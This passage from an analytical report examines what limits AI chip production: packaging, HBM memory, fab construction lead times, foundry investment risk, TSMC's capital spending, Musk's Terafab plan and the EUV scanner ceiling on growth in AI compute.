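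A 20% increase in the price of CoWoS wafers would hardly reduce demand. Epoch AI assumes a price of $12,000–17,000 per wafer. At 12 packages per wafer, the increase would add at most about $280 to each package, which is little compared with the thousands of dollars of memory it contains.

Packaging customers also have alternatives. Chiam and colleagues report that two specialist packaging companies, Amkor and ASE, can do some of the work, and that some Google and Amazon chips use EMIB, Intel's rival technology. HBM has no comparable substitute, which is one reason to expect packaging shortages to ease sooner than HBM shortages.

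### Can two inputs be bottlenecks at once?

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that N3 wafers, N2 wafers and CoWoS were all in short supply in September 2026. HBM was also short. Under the simple formula for accelerator output, they could not all be bottlenecks. If there are exactly enough logic dies and HBM for 1 million accelerators, output rises only when both increase. Both limit output, but neither meets the definition of a bottleneck, because more of either one alone adds nothing.

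The answer changes when companies make different kinds of accelerator. Suppose there are 2,000 logic dies and 6,000 HBM stacks. A large accelerator uses two logic dies and eight stacks, and a small one uses two logic dies and four stacks. The large one is worth 1.5 times as much as the small one. The table shows the most valuable mix.

| Supply | Large accelerators | Small accelerators | Total value, in small accelerators |
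|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 500 | 1,250 |
| 100 more logic dies | 450 | 600 | 1,275 |
| 400 more HBM stacks | 600 | 400 | 1,300 |

More of either input now raises the value of output, so both are bottlenecks if output means the value of what the accelerators can do. Extra HBM makes more of the accelerators large, but their number stays at 1,000, so HBM is not a bottleneck if output means the number of chips.

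Companies that expect a shortage buy early, so a supplier can be sold out while some of its product sits unused in a customer's warehouse. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that about half of the portion belonging to Nvidia's AI business was HBM.

Suppliers also plan around each other's limits. Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC has little reason to build more CoWoS capacity than its N3 wafers can fill. If TSMC plans this way, packaging will look tight even when logic limits output, and a sudden increase in CoWoS capacity alone would produce few more accelerators.

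## Why new capacity arrives years after demand

Lead time is the time between deciding to add capacity and getting the first output from it. C.C. Wei told analysts on TSMC's April 2026 call that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. A foundry that wants more wafers in 2029 therefore has to start spending in 2026, before it knows how many its customers will buy.

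### From an empty site to wafers for sale

The owner of a new fab first needs a site, permits, electricity and water. Builders then put up the shell, which is the structure without its equipment, and fit out the cleanroom inside it with filters, fans and pipes for gases and chemicals. Next, crews install and adjust the tools. Engineers qualify the tools and the process by running test wafers until the chips meet customers' requirements, and then production ramps up.

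Some of these stages overlap. An owner orders tools long before the cleanroom is ready, and the first to be installed can start work while crews install the rest. But qualification can't be much shorter than the cycle time, about three months at N3, because engineers need chips that have gone through the whole line.

| TSMC fab | Starting point | Volume production | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
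| Kumamoto, Japan, first fab | Construction began in 2022 | Late 2024 | About 2½ years |
| Arizona, first fab | Construction began in 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3½ years |
| Arizona, second fab | Construction began in late 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (plan) | Nearly 5 years |
| Kumamoto, second fab | Construction under way by January 2026 | 2028 (plan) | At least 2 years |
| Tainan, Taiwan, latest N3 fab | Announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 (plan) | 15–20 months |
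| Brazos County, Texas | Filing in November 2026 | 2031 (plan) | More than 4 years |

Much work remains after a fab's building is finished. TSMC had completed the building for its second Arizona fab by January 2026 and planned to install the tools that year. Volume production is scheduled to start about a year and a half after the building was ready, even on the latest schedule, which 张 reports is slightly earlier than the previous one.

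The first Kumamoto fab took less time to build than the first Arizona fab, partly because it makes older and simpler chips. Arizona also had a shortage of workers who knew how to install the tools. The schedule for the latest Tainan fab is shorter than the two to three years Wei gave, so TSMC had probably prepared much of the site before the announcement.

The Texas date is harder to interpret. Downing (2026), in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, reports that TSMC has budgeted most of the project's $14 billion of tools for 2030. TSMC may be putting other sites first, in which case the work itself requires less than four years.

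### The cleanroom shortage of 2026

In 2026 TSMC had orders for more N3 wafers and the money to buy more tools, but too little cleanroom space to put them in. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected this shortage of space to keep TSMC from meeting demand for another two years. Memory makers were short of cleanroom space too. Until new buildings are ready, one customer can get many more wafers only if another gives some up.

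Cleanroom space is a small part of a fab's cost. The building and cleanroom account for $5 billion of the $30 billion fab in the example. If the owner finished them early and left them empty, depreciation would cost $0.4 billion a year and financing at 9.5% about $0.5 billion. The owner could then respond to a surge in demand in the time it takes to get and qualify tools, without first having to build. When an analyst asked Wei in April whether TSMC would build cleanroom space ahead of need, he said only that it was speeding up construction and tool purchases.

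A cleanroom can't produce chips without tools. According to Wang, Wei said in June that the tools for advanced chips were also in short supply, and that toolmakers blamed a lack of components.

### Why a data centre can follow demand more closely

Patel says a data centre takes less than a year to build, and that Amazon has built some in as little as eight months. That doesn't include arranging the electricity supply, which cloud companies told Wei they had started planning five or six years earlier. Patel says Google has already paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. A company that has secured land and power can add buildings quickly, but one that hasn't may wait as long as a foundry does for a new factory.

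A long lead time makes forecasting mistakes more expensive. If demand grows at a yearly rate g but a supplier plans for a lower rate h, then after a lead time of T years its capacity falls short by:

shortfall = 1 − [(1 + h) / (1 + g)]^T

TSMC expects its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by 55% a year, or slightly more, between 2024 and 2029. Suppose demand grows by 55% a year and suppliers plan for 45%.

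| Lead time | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 4% |
| 3 years | 18% |
| 5 years | 28% |

A data centre company can correct its plan when it starts its next building, but a foundry may not notice its mistake until several years of construction are behind schedule.

### The cost of an idle fab and of a missing one

Suppose a foundry is deciding whether to build another $30 billion fab like the one in the earlier examples. To recover its money over five years with a return of 9.5%, it needs $7.8 billion a year. Staff and other fixed costs add $1.2 billion, so the fab costs $9 billion a year even if it makes nothing. At full load, it sells 600,000 wafers a year at $30,000 each, which leaves $16.2 billion after paying $3,000 per wafer for materials and energy.

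| Result for the foundry, per year | Strong demand | No demand |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the fab | Gains $7.2 billion | Loses $9 billion |
| Doesn't build it | $0 | $0 |

If p is the probability of strong demand, the fab is worth building when:

p × $16.2 billion > $9 billion

The foundry should therefore build only if it thinks the chance of strong demand is above 56%. This is a harsh test, because real demand rarely disappears for five years and the tools usually last longer than that. A milder slump would lower the threshold.

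If the foundry doesn't build and demand is strong, it misses $7.2 billion a year in profit, but no loss appears in its accounts. It may not even be worse off, because if it already runs four such fabs and the shortage lets it charge 10% more, those fabs together earn an extra $7.2 billion. This advantage lasts only until customers find another supplier, which is one reason Wei says TSMC doesn't want to leave business to others.

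Customers can lose much more than the foundry when a fab isn't built. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion. The 55,000 N3 wafers it needs would cost about $1.4 billion at reported prices, less than 3% of the total. If customers earned $100,000 of profit from the chips on each wafer, the new fab would be worth another $60 billion a year to them when demand is strong. Counting both sides' profits, the fab would be worth building if the chance of strong demand were above 12%.

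Between 12% and 56%, not building is in the foundry's own interest, even though building would produce a greater combined gain for the foundry and its customers. Customers can make building worthwhile for the foundry by paying more or taking on some of the risk.

### Orders that overstate demand

A foundry can't decide how much capacity to build just by adding up its orders. In a shortage, customers may order more than they need because they expect to receive less than they order.

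Suppose customers need 100,000 wafers a month and a foundry can make 80,000. It gives each customer 80% of its order. A customer that needs 100 wafers then orders 125. Once every customer does this, orders rise to 125,000 and the foundry can fill only 64% of them. If customers adjust again, orders rise to 156,000, although customers still need only 100,000. When the foundry later adds capacity, the extra orders disappear. Customers that have built up stocks may also stop buying for a while, so orders can fall below what they need.

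Swings in demand get larger further up the supply chain, which operations researchers call the bullwhip effect. A chipmaker with capacity for 100,000 wafers a month buys tools for another 10,000 if it expects demand to grow by 10% in a year. If it expects 20%, its tool orders double. If it expects no growth, it buys little beyond replacements. The toolmakers' own suppliers can see even bigger changes.

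TSMC's tool purchases in 2026 show how quickly such plans change. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* reports that the company estimated its needs in late 2025, then raised the estimate to 1.5 times the original by the end of March and 1.9 times by July. A toolmaker that had planned its output around the first estimate would have made far too few tools. Over about the same period, TSMC's forecast for 2026 revenue rose by around 8%, though the two increases are only loosely comparable because the new tools are mainly for wafers it will sell in later years.

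The midpoint of TSMC's spending budget for 2026 also rose by only about 15%, perhaps because TSMC will receive and pay for many of the tools after that year.

TSMC tries to estimate the real demand behind its orders by talking to its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies. It also compares the orders with the supply of other data centre equipment, such as server racks and cooling systems. These checks can reveal when a customer orders too much, but they are less useful if the whole industry overestimates how much people will pay for AI.

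### What memory makers learned from past slumps

Memory makers have good reason to fear building too much. High prices encourage several of them to build fabs at once, and the new fabs then open at about the same time. Because one company's standard memory can usually replace another's, the extra supply lowers prices for all of them.

Some companies did not survive the slumps that followed. The German memory maker Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009, and Elpida of Japan filed for bankruptcy protection in 2012. More recently, Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, when it lost $5.8 billion.

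Chipmakers usually cut back on building during a slump. In late 2022, SK Hynix planned to cut its 2023 investment by more than half. That protected its finances but left less new capacity for the memory shortage of 2026. Patel says many suppliers, including ASML, remain cautious because they have lived through several booms and slumps. He says they keep calling his demand forecasts too high, even after earlier ones have proved right.

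### Did TSMC build too little?

TSMC's capital spending fell after 2022 and did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

| Year | Capital spending | Revenue | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $30 billion | $57 billion | 53% |
| 2022 | $36 billion | $76 billion | 48% |
| 2023 | $30 billion | $69 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $30 billion | $90 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $41 billion | $122 billion | 33% |
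| 2026 (plan) | $60–64 billion | about $176 billion | 34–36% |

Chiam and colleagues argue that this left TSMC "caught flat-footed" by a boom in AI computing that began in late 2022. Because fabs take years to build, the company had to decide on most of its 2026 capacity in 2023 and 2024, when it was spending less than in 2022.

If TSMC had kept spending at the 2022 level in both years, it would have invested about $12 billion more. If three-quarters of that had gone to N3, TSMC would have had about 20,000 more N3 wafers a month in 2026, an increase of around 12%. This rough estimate assumes that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs $22 billion, roughly midway between Bajarin's estimates for N5 and N2. The extra wafers would have eased the shortage but probably not ended it.

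TSMC had good reason to be cautious in 2023. Its wafer shipments fell by more than a fifth that year, so it already had idle machines. Processors for AI servers brought in only about 6% of its revenue. In July 2023 it expected that share to reach the low teens within five years, a bold forecast at the time. By 2025, AI accelerators, a similar category, made up a high-teens percentage of much larger revenue.

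Epoch AI's estimates suggest that packaging and memory, rather than logic wafers, limited AI chip production in 2024 and 2025. The main AI accelerators moved to the N3 process only in 2026, so extra N3 fabs opened in 2025 would at first have made mostly phone and PC chips or stood partly empty.

TSMC's decisions in 2024 are harder to justify. Its revenue grew by 30% that year and demand for AI chips was obvious, yet its capital spending fell slightly. In January it also delayed the opening of its second Arizona fab from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. Even if the company doubted that demand would last, it could have built more cleanrooms and waited to buy the tools.

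Wei still had doubts in January 2026. When an analyst asked about a possible AI bubble, he said, "I'm also very nervous about it," and that careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. Cloud companies had shown him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he was satisfied that demand was real. But when asked whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row, he said he did not know.

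TSMC nevertheless raised its 2026 budget in July from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. By October it had nearly 20 fabs under construction. It has not given a budget for 2027, but 张 reports an average analyst forecast of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs expecting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. Much of the capacity this money pays for will open in 2028 or later, so the risk of building too much is larger now than in 2023.

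### How customers can take on the risk

A customer that wants a foundry to build more capacity can promise to pay even if it ends up not needing the wafers. The simplest way is to place an order it can't cancel. It can also pay a deposit, which the foundry credits against later purchases but keeps if the customer never makes them. Or it can buy the tools itself and have the foundry run them.

The table applies these arrangements to the $30 billion fab, in the case where there turns out to be no real demand for it.

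| Arrangement | Foundry's result per year if there is no demand |
|---|---|
| The foundry carries all the risk | Loses $9 billion |
| Customers pay a deposit of $9 billion | Loses $6.7 billion |
| Customers buy all the tools, for $25 billion | Loses $2.5 billion |
| Customers place binding orders for 60% of output | Gains $0.7 billion |

Binding orders for 56% of the fab's output are enough to cover its costs, even if the rest goes unsold. If demand is weak, the customers lose money on chips they can't use. They may still prefer placing binding orders, because they gain much more than the foundry if demand is strong.

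Early commitments also determine who gets scarce wafers. According to Patel, Nvidia won a large share of N3 capacity because it placed non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon, and may have paid deposits. When Google asked for more in late 2025, TSMC could offer it perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026.

A customer's promise to pay protects a supplier only if the customer has the money. Patel says that for about four months, suppliers of computing capacity refused to sign deals with OpenAI because it did not have the money, then changed their minds after it raised more. A foundry faces the same problem if its largest orders come from companies that all depend on the AI boom, because a slump that leaves its fabs empty could also leave those customers unable to pay.

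### Terafab

Elon Musk's planned chip factory, Terafab, is an attempt by customers to stop depending on the foundries' decisions. *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it would supply only Musk's companies: Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI. Since the same group would own the fab and use the chips, it would receive all the benefit of extra capacity and bear all the cost if demand disappeared. In the earlier example, it would build at any probability above 12%.

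The plan covers two sites in Texas. Construction at Tesla's Austin campus began in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (2026). The main production site is in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, where SpaceX plans to spend an initial $16.8 billion. Builders had poured foundations in Texas by late September, according to Jin's *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (2026).

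The later stages of Terafab are much less certain. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gives a possible expansion to $119 billion, test chips in 2027 and a timeline of 2028. But a SpaceX filing leaves specific projects, dates and spending for SpaceX and Tesla to negotiate later (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk’s Terafab*).

SpaceX and Tesla plan to spend an initial $16.8 billion on a chip plant in Texas. At $30 billion for 50,000 wafers a month, that would buy capacity for about 28,000 N2 wafers a month, less than a third of what one analyst expects TSMC to have by the end of 2026. It would buy less if some of the money went to memory or packaging. Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026) gives the planned area as more than 100 million square feet. The initial budget is under $170 per square foot, far too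 little to build and equip a cleanroom, so that area must be for the full plan.

Terafab also needs a manufacturing process. Intel joined the project in April 2026 and is expected to contribute its knowledge of chip design, manufacturing and packaging. TSMC could be a second source, and Musk confirmed on 3 October that he was in talks with the company. Four days later he said his own companies would build and run Terafab, and that TSMC might at most sublease part of it.

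TSMC publicly acknowledged the talks for the first time on 15 October, according to *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026). Wei said the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use some of Terafab's capacity. He left the form of any deal open, except that "the fab has to be run by TSMC." In early November, *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen* (Seyfferth, 2026) cited a DIGITIMES report that Musk was giving way and might let TSMC build and operate the plant. Neither company has announced an agreement.

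Both sides could gain from a deal. Musk would get a process that already works and engineers who know how to run it. TSMC might get cleanroom space, which it lacked most in 2026, at someone else's expense. But it would also be teaching its methods in a building owned by a customer that plans to make its own chips, which helps explain why TSMC insists on control.

Musk has the money to build without persuading a foundry that demand is real, but he still faces most of the wait. By Wei's figures, a fab that broke ground in April 2026 would be ready between spring 2028 and spring 2029 and would reach full volume between 2029 and 2031. Test chips could come in 2027 from a small pilot line or one of Intel's existing fabs. Terafab must also compete with TSMC and other established buyers for tools, which toolmakers can't produce fast enough to meet demand.

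Unlike TSMC, new owners also have to hire and train a workforce, and they are likely to have more defects at first than a company that has run the process elsewhere. Wei estimates that customers need two to three years to design a product that makes full use of an advanced process, but they can do much of this work during construction. A deal with TSMC would reduce the risk of a slow increase in production more than it would shorten construction.

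A customer that needs chips sooner has to buy existing capacity, either by outbidding other customers or by finding a foundry with room to spare. Tesla has done the latter by ordering chips from Samsung as well as TSMC. A company can get more wafers this way within months, but total supply rises only if the machines would otherwise have been idle.

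## Does fab capacity limit how fast AI compute can grow?

AI companies as a group can gain wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers only until AI uses nearly all of those that suit it. After that, AI compute can grow only as fast as the other sources of growth allow.

The computing power that new AI chips add in a year is:

compute added = W × s × n × p

W is the number of leading-edge wafers that fabs make in a year, s is the share that goes to AI, n is the number of good chips per wafer, and p is the performance of each chip. Because the four terms are multiplied together, their yearly growth factors multiply too. If fabs make 30% more wafers, each wafer yields 40% more computing power (n × p), and AI's share stays the same, the industry adds 1.3 × 1.4, or about 1.8, times as much AI compute as the year before.

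Compute is currently growing faster than 1.8 times a year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At the slower rate, it would double every 14 months instead of every nine. After five years, the computing power added each year would be 98 times as large at the faster rate and 20 times as large at the slower one.

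Epoch AI estimates that AI compute grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, and has grown more slowly since. It also finds signs of further slowing since 2024, but these are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

These figures are for newly added compute. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total in use has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The total responds slowly to changes in additions because it includes chips from several earlier years. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at the same rate.

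### The argument in four premises

The case that fabs will slow AI down has four premises:

1. Frontier AI needs leading-edge wafers.
2. The supply of these wafers can grow only so fast.
3. AI's share of them cannot pass 100%.
4. Gains in computing power per wafer are limited.

If all four are true, growth must slow once chipmakers can't shift any more wafers from other uses to AI, but it need not stop. Even at 1.8 times a year, the amount of compute the industry adds annually would grow tenfold in about four years.

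The second premise is the easiest to quantify. The estimates given earlier put TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 at about 200,000 N3 wafers and 90,000 N2 wafers a month. If N2 doubles to 180,000 a month by the end of 2027, roughly in line with TSMC's plans, and N3 reaches 220,000, the combined total rises from 290,000 to 400,000, or by 38%. Some of the new N3 capacity comes from converted N5 tools, which also made AI chips, so the supply of wafers usable for AI grows by less. Growth of 30% a year is a reasonable working estimate, but it could be ten percentage points too high or too low.

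Two Nvidia chips give a rough measure for the fourth premise. By Patel's figures, the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020 on a 7 nm process, does 312 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, and Rubin does about 5,000 trillion, or 16 times as many. Rubin has two large dies and the A100 has one, so the gain per die is about eightfold, or 41% a year over six years.

Higher yield can add to this gain only until every die is usable. If 67% of large dies are usable, as in the earlier example with spare cores, a perfect process would give only 1.5 times as many usable dies.

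### How much of N3 goes to AI

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues modelled AI's share of N3 output at just under 60% in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures include accelerators, the ordinary processors that work alongside them and the networking chips that connect them.

| Yearly growth factor | 2026 to 2027 | From 86% to 100% | After reallocation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
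| AI's share | 1.43 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Computing power per wafer | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Compute added | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The first column is close to Epoch AI's measured rate of 2.5, but the match is partly coincidental. Nvidia is moving its accelerators to N3 from a version of N5, so some of the rise in AI's share of N3 comes with a fall in its share of N5. AI's share of all advanced wafers is therefore growing more slowly than its share of N3.

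Phones are the next largest user of N3. Chiam and colleagues expected phone chips to take 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Moving a quarter of those to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin processors, or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 accelerators, if the memory and packaging were available. At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt of data centre capacity, that quarter would supply chips for about 2 gigawatts, and all the phone wafers would supply chips for about 8.

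AI chips can also take capacity from other customers on a new node. Patel said in March that N2 was then suitable only for phone chips, but AMD's next accelerator will use it for its main processor dies. AI brought in about a third of TSMC's total revenue in mid-2026, according to *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Prickett Morgan, 2026). That share could in principle triple, but much of the remaining revenue comes from older nodes or from server processors that data centres need anyway.

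TSMC may also choose to keep AI's share below the maximum. Patel says TSMC prefers to allocate wafers to makers of server processors over makers of AI accelerators, because demand for server processors is steadier. Reallocation could continue for several years across N3 and N2 combined, but it will probably end well before AI takes all of their capacity.

### Patel's EUV ceiling

Patel argues that the limit on AI compute will move down the supply chain and reach ASML's EUV scanners by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 he used this argument to estimate the most AI capacity the world could add in a year by 2030.

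| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers for one gigawatt of Rubin accelerators | 55,000 |
| EUV exposures for those wafers, at 20 each | 1.1 million |
| EUV exposures for the 5 nm and memory wafers | about 0.9 million |
| Total EUV exposures per gigawatt | about 2 million |
| Exposures per scanner per year, at 75 an hour and 90% availability | 591,000 |
| Scanners needed to supply one gigawatt a year | about 3.5 |
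| Scanners in use by the end of 2030 | 700 |
| Gigawatts per year, if AI uses every scanner | 200 |

Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives 3.4, which Patel rounds up. He gets to 700 scanners by starting with the 250–300 that chipmakers already had and adding 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and then a yearly number that rises to 100 by 2030.

A scanner keeps working for many years, so the number installed determines how much AI capacity the industry can add each year. The number ASML ships determines how fast that yearly amount grows. Seventy new scanners let the industry add an extra 20 gigawatts of AI capacity every year.

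Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts is high compared with current plans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of it. Patel estimates that the United States is adding about 20 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the same share applies to this year's capacity, the world is adding about 28 gigawatts.

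Going from 28 gigawatts to 200 in four years requires growth of 64% a year. If each gigawatt also delivers 40% more computing power every year, compute could grow 2.3-fold a year until 2030, slightly below the current rate. That would require using every EUV scanner in the world for AI, leaving none for phones or ordinary PCs. If AI gets half of them, compute could grow 1.9-fold a year.

The ceiling is also based on only one kind of machine. Supplying 200 gigawatts a year would take 11 million N3 wafers, or about 920,000 a month, which is more than three times TSMC's likely N3 and N2 capacity at the end of 2026. At $30 billion for every 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity, the extra fabs would cost about $380 billion. Spread over four years, that is $95 billion a year, about one and a half times TSMC's whole budget for 2026. The 200 gigawatts would also need 2.8 million memory wafers a month.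 Patel himself notes that no company makes a million wafers a month on any one node.

The 200-gigawatt figure is therefore better read as what the scanners could support if nothing else limited production. Several of its inputs could also change. Memory makers are using EUV for more layers, and if that raised the total to 2.5 million exposures per gigawatt, the ceiling would drop to about 165 gigawatts. Faster scanners would raise the ceiling, but Patel left them out to keep the calculation simple.

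### What ASML has planned since March

ASML has since announced larger increases than Patel expected. In July, ASML (2026) gave its 2026 capacity as about 65 low-NA EUV scanners, the standard type rather than the newer, more expensive one. It planned 30% more for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. An analyst on the results call took that to mean about 110 in 2028, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Patel had expected ASML to reach a little over 100 only at the end of the decade.

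The next table adds these shipments to an installed base of 275, the middle of Patel's range. The 2025 shipment figure comes from StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

| Year | Scanners shipped | Installed at year end | Growth in installed base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | 275 | – |
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 (plan) | 85 | 425 | 25% |
| 2028 (under study) | 110 | 535 | 26% |

ASML's scanner shipments grow by 30% a year, but the installed base grows by only about 25%. If ASML then held its output at 110 scanners a year, growth in the installed base would fall to 17% by 2030. ASML has to keep increasing its annual output for the installed base to grow at a steady rate.

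Newer scanners also process more wafers per hour. On the July call, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that 30% more scanners in 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity, because the company would be shipping faster models. This implies the average new scanner will be about 12% faster than in 2026. The planned model rated at 260 wafers an hour will ship in small numbers in 2027 and larger numbers from 2028, according to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

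Upgrades to existing scanners also add capacity. In ASML's (2026) July interview, Dassen said that many upgrades are mainly software and take little machine time to install. An upgrade that made 340 scanners 5% faster would add as much capacity as 17 new ones, without more cleanroom space.

The table below recalculates Patel's ceiling with these changes. It keeps his 2 million exposures per gigawatt and his speed for the 275 older scanners. In the rows with faster scanners, scanners shipped from 2026 onward average 105 wafers an hour over all hours, which is the estimate given earlier for ASML's current model.

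| Scanners at the end of 2030 | Number | Ceiling if AI uses all of them | Ceiling if AI uses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 700 | 200 GW a year | 100 GW a year |
| ASML's plans, then 110 a year | 755 | 220 GW a year | 110 GW a year |
| The same, with faster scanners | 755 | 300 GW a year | 150 GW a year |
| Output grows 30% a year to 2030, with faster scanners | 864 | 350 GW a year | 175 GW a year |

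The speed of the machines matters more here than their number. The figures in all four rows are slightly too high for 2030, because scanners that ASML ships late that year would expose few wafers before it ended.

ASML expects to reach its 2027 and 2028 targets in its existing cleanrooms, partly by building each scanner faster. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML aims to cut the time between the start of assembly and shipping from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16. The same space would then produce about 3.4 scanners a year instead of 2.4, an increase of roughly 40%. ASML is shortening its tests and giving production cleanroom space it had used for research. The two planned increases of 30% compound to 69%, so shorter build times cover only part of the plan.

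In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that even the planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). ASML is looking for ways to increase output further, especially from 2028, and in September it began building a second large campus in Eindhoven. Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

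Fouquet's statement supports the second premise, because it means chipmakers would add capacity faster if they could get the machines. But Nordqvist (2026) points out in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that the shortfall is based on customers' forecasts, which can change before delivery. When a supplier is nearly sold out, its customers also have a reason to ask for more than they need, just as a foundry's customers do.

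### Could older nodes make up the difference?

Taken literally, the first premise is already false. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin accelerators in 2026, and Blackwell uses a version of N5, which is no longer leading-edge. ASML reports that chipmakers are adding capacity at 5 and 4 nm because AI companies want it. The premise is more plausible if it covers every node that depends on EUV.

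Fabs can make 7 nm chips without EUV. Patel's interviewer suggested that if EUV scanners became the limit, AI companies could go back to 7 nm and accept less computing power per wafer. A new 7 nm design could use many improvements Nvidia has made since the A100, so it wouldn't be as far behind current chips as the A100 is.

Patel agrees that this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but he doubts it would happen on a large scale. A large AI model runs on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has spread one model over 160. Data moves far more slowly between chips than within one, and about ten times slower again between racks. The same model needs more chips if each one is less powerful, so more of the data has to travel over the slower connections. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work.

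Suppose a new 7 nm accelerator provides a quarter as much computing power per wafer as an N3 one. If AI companies took over 150,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, they would gain the equivalent of 37,500 N3 wafers a month. AI uses about 100,000 N3 wafers a month, 60% of N3 output, so this would raise the AI supply by 37%.

That is a large but one-time gain. When compute is growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, a 37% increase equals about six months of growth. To raise the growth rate permanently, chipmakers would have to keep adding 7 nm capacity every year. The extra accelerators would also need HBM and packaging. Epoch AI found that these, rather than logic dies, limited production in 2025. If memory is still the bottleneck, more 7 nm wafers would add little compute.

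China is the main exception, because its chipmakers can't buy EUV scanners and already make AI chips at 7 nm. Patel notes that Huawei compensates partly by putting two dies in one package. He expects China to have working EUV scanners by 2030, but not to be making many of them.

### Better chips from the same wafers

Chip designers can improve performance without a new node. Patel compares Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which both use versions of N5. When each runs a large model at 100 tokens a second per user, Blackwell can do about 20 times as much work, though its raw calculating speed is only two or three times as high. Most of the improvement comes from faster connections between chips and from software.

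A broader measure shows a smaller but still large gain in the work done per unit of computing power. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates how much work the world's AI chips can do when running AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. That capacity grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier.

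Designers have also gained speed by using numbers with fewer bits, which let a circuit do more calculations. Nvidia has moved its focus from 16-bit numbers in the A100 to 8-bit in Hopper and mainly 4-bit in Rubin. That is two halvings, and only two more are possible before numbers are down to a single bit.

This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, at least for running models. If we measure growth by the number of tasks AI can do, it could stay above 2.5 times a year even after growth in raw compute slowed to 1.8 times a year. The gains will probably get smaller, though. Connecting a whole rack of chips so that they behave like one processor was a large step that designers can't repeat in the same form, and they can only shorten the numbers that chips calculate with so far.

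Some apparent gains in chip performance also use more silicon. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You found that Broadcom, which produces Google's accelerators, shipped about 65% more of them in one quarter but twice as much computing power, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful. If the newer chips have larger or more numerous dies, their computing power per wafer rose by less than that. Nvidia plans to put four dies in its next version of Rubin, which will make each accelerator much faster without increasing the computing power per wafer.

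### Higher prices and more supply

The premise about wafer supply depends on what buyers will pay. If compute becomes more valuable, AI companies can offer more for wafers, foundries more for scanners, and ASML more to its suppliers.

Buyers could pay much more for scanners. Patel estimates that making the chips for one gigawatt of data centre capacity a year takes 3.5 scanners, which cost about $1.2 billion in total, while a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion. If the scanners last ten years, they cost about $120 million per gigawatt. Doubling their price would add about 0.2% to the cost of the data centre.

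Buyers are likely to stay willing to pay for compute. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Patel has seen AI labs sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, though the chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. Prices like these also give owners a reason to keep old chips running, which adds to total compute without using new wafers.

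Even with more money, ASML can't quickly increase its output of scanners. Each one contains about 18 very precise mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there make them. ASML builds the light source in San Diego and another main part in Connecticut. It ships the finished machine in pieces and reassembles it at the customer's fab, which takes many months. If one supplier can't expand, the others can't make up for it.

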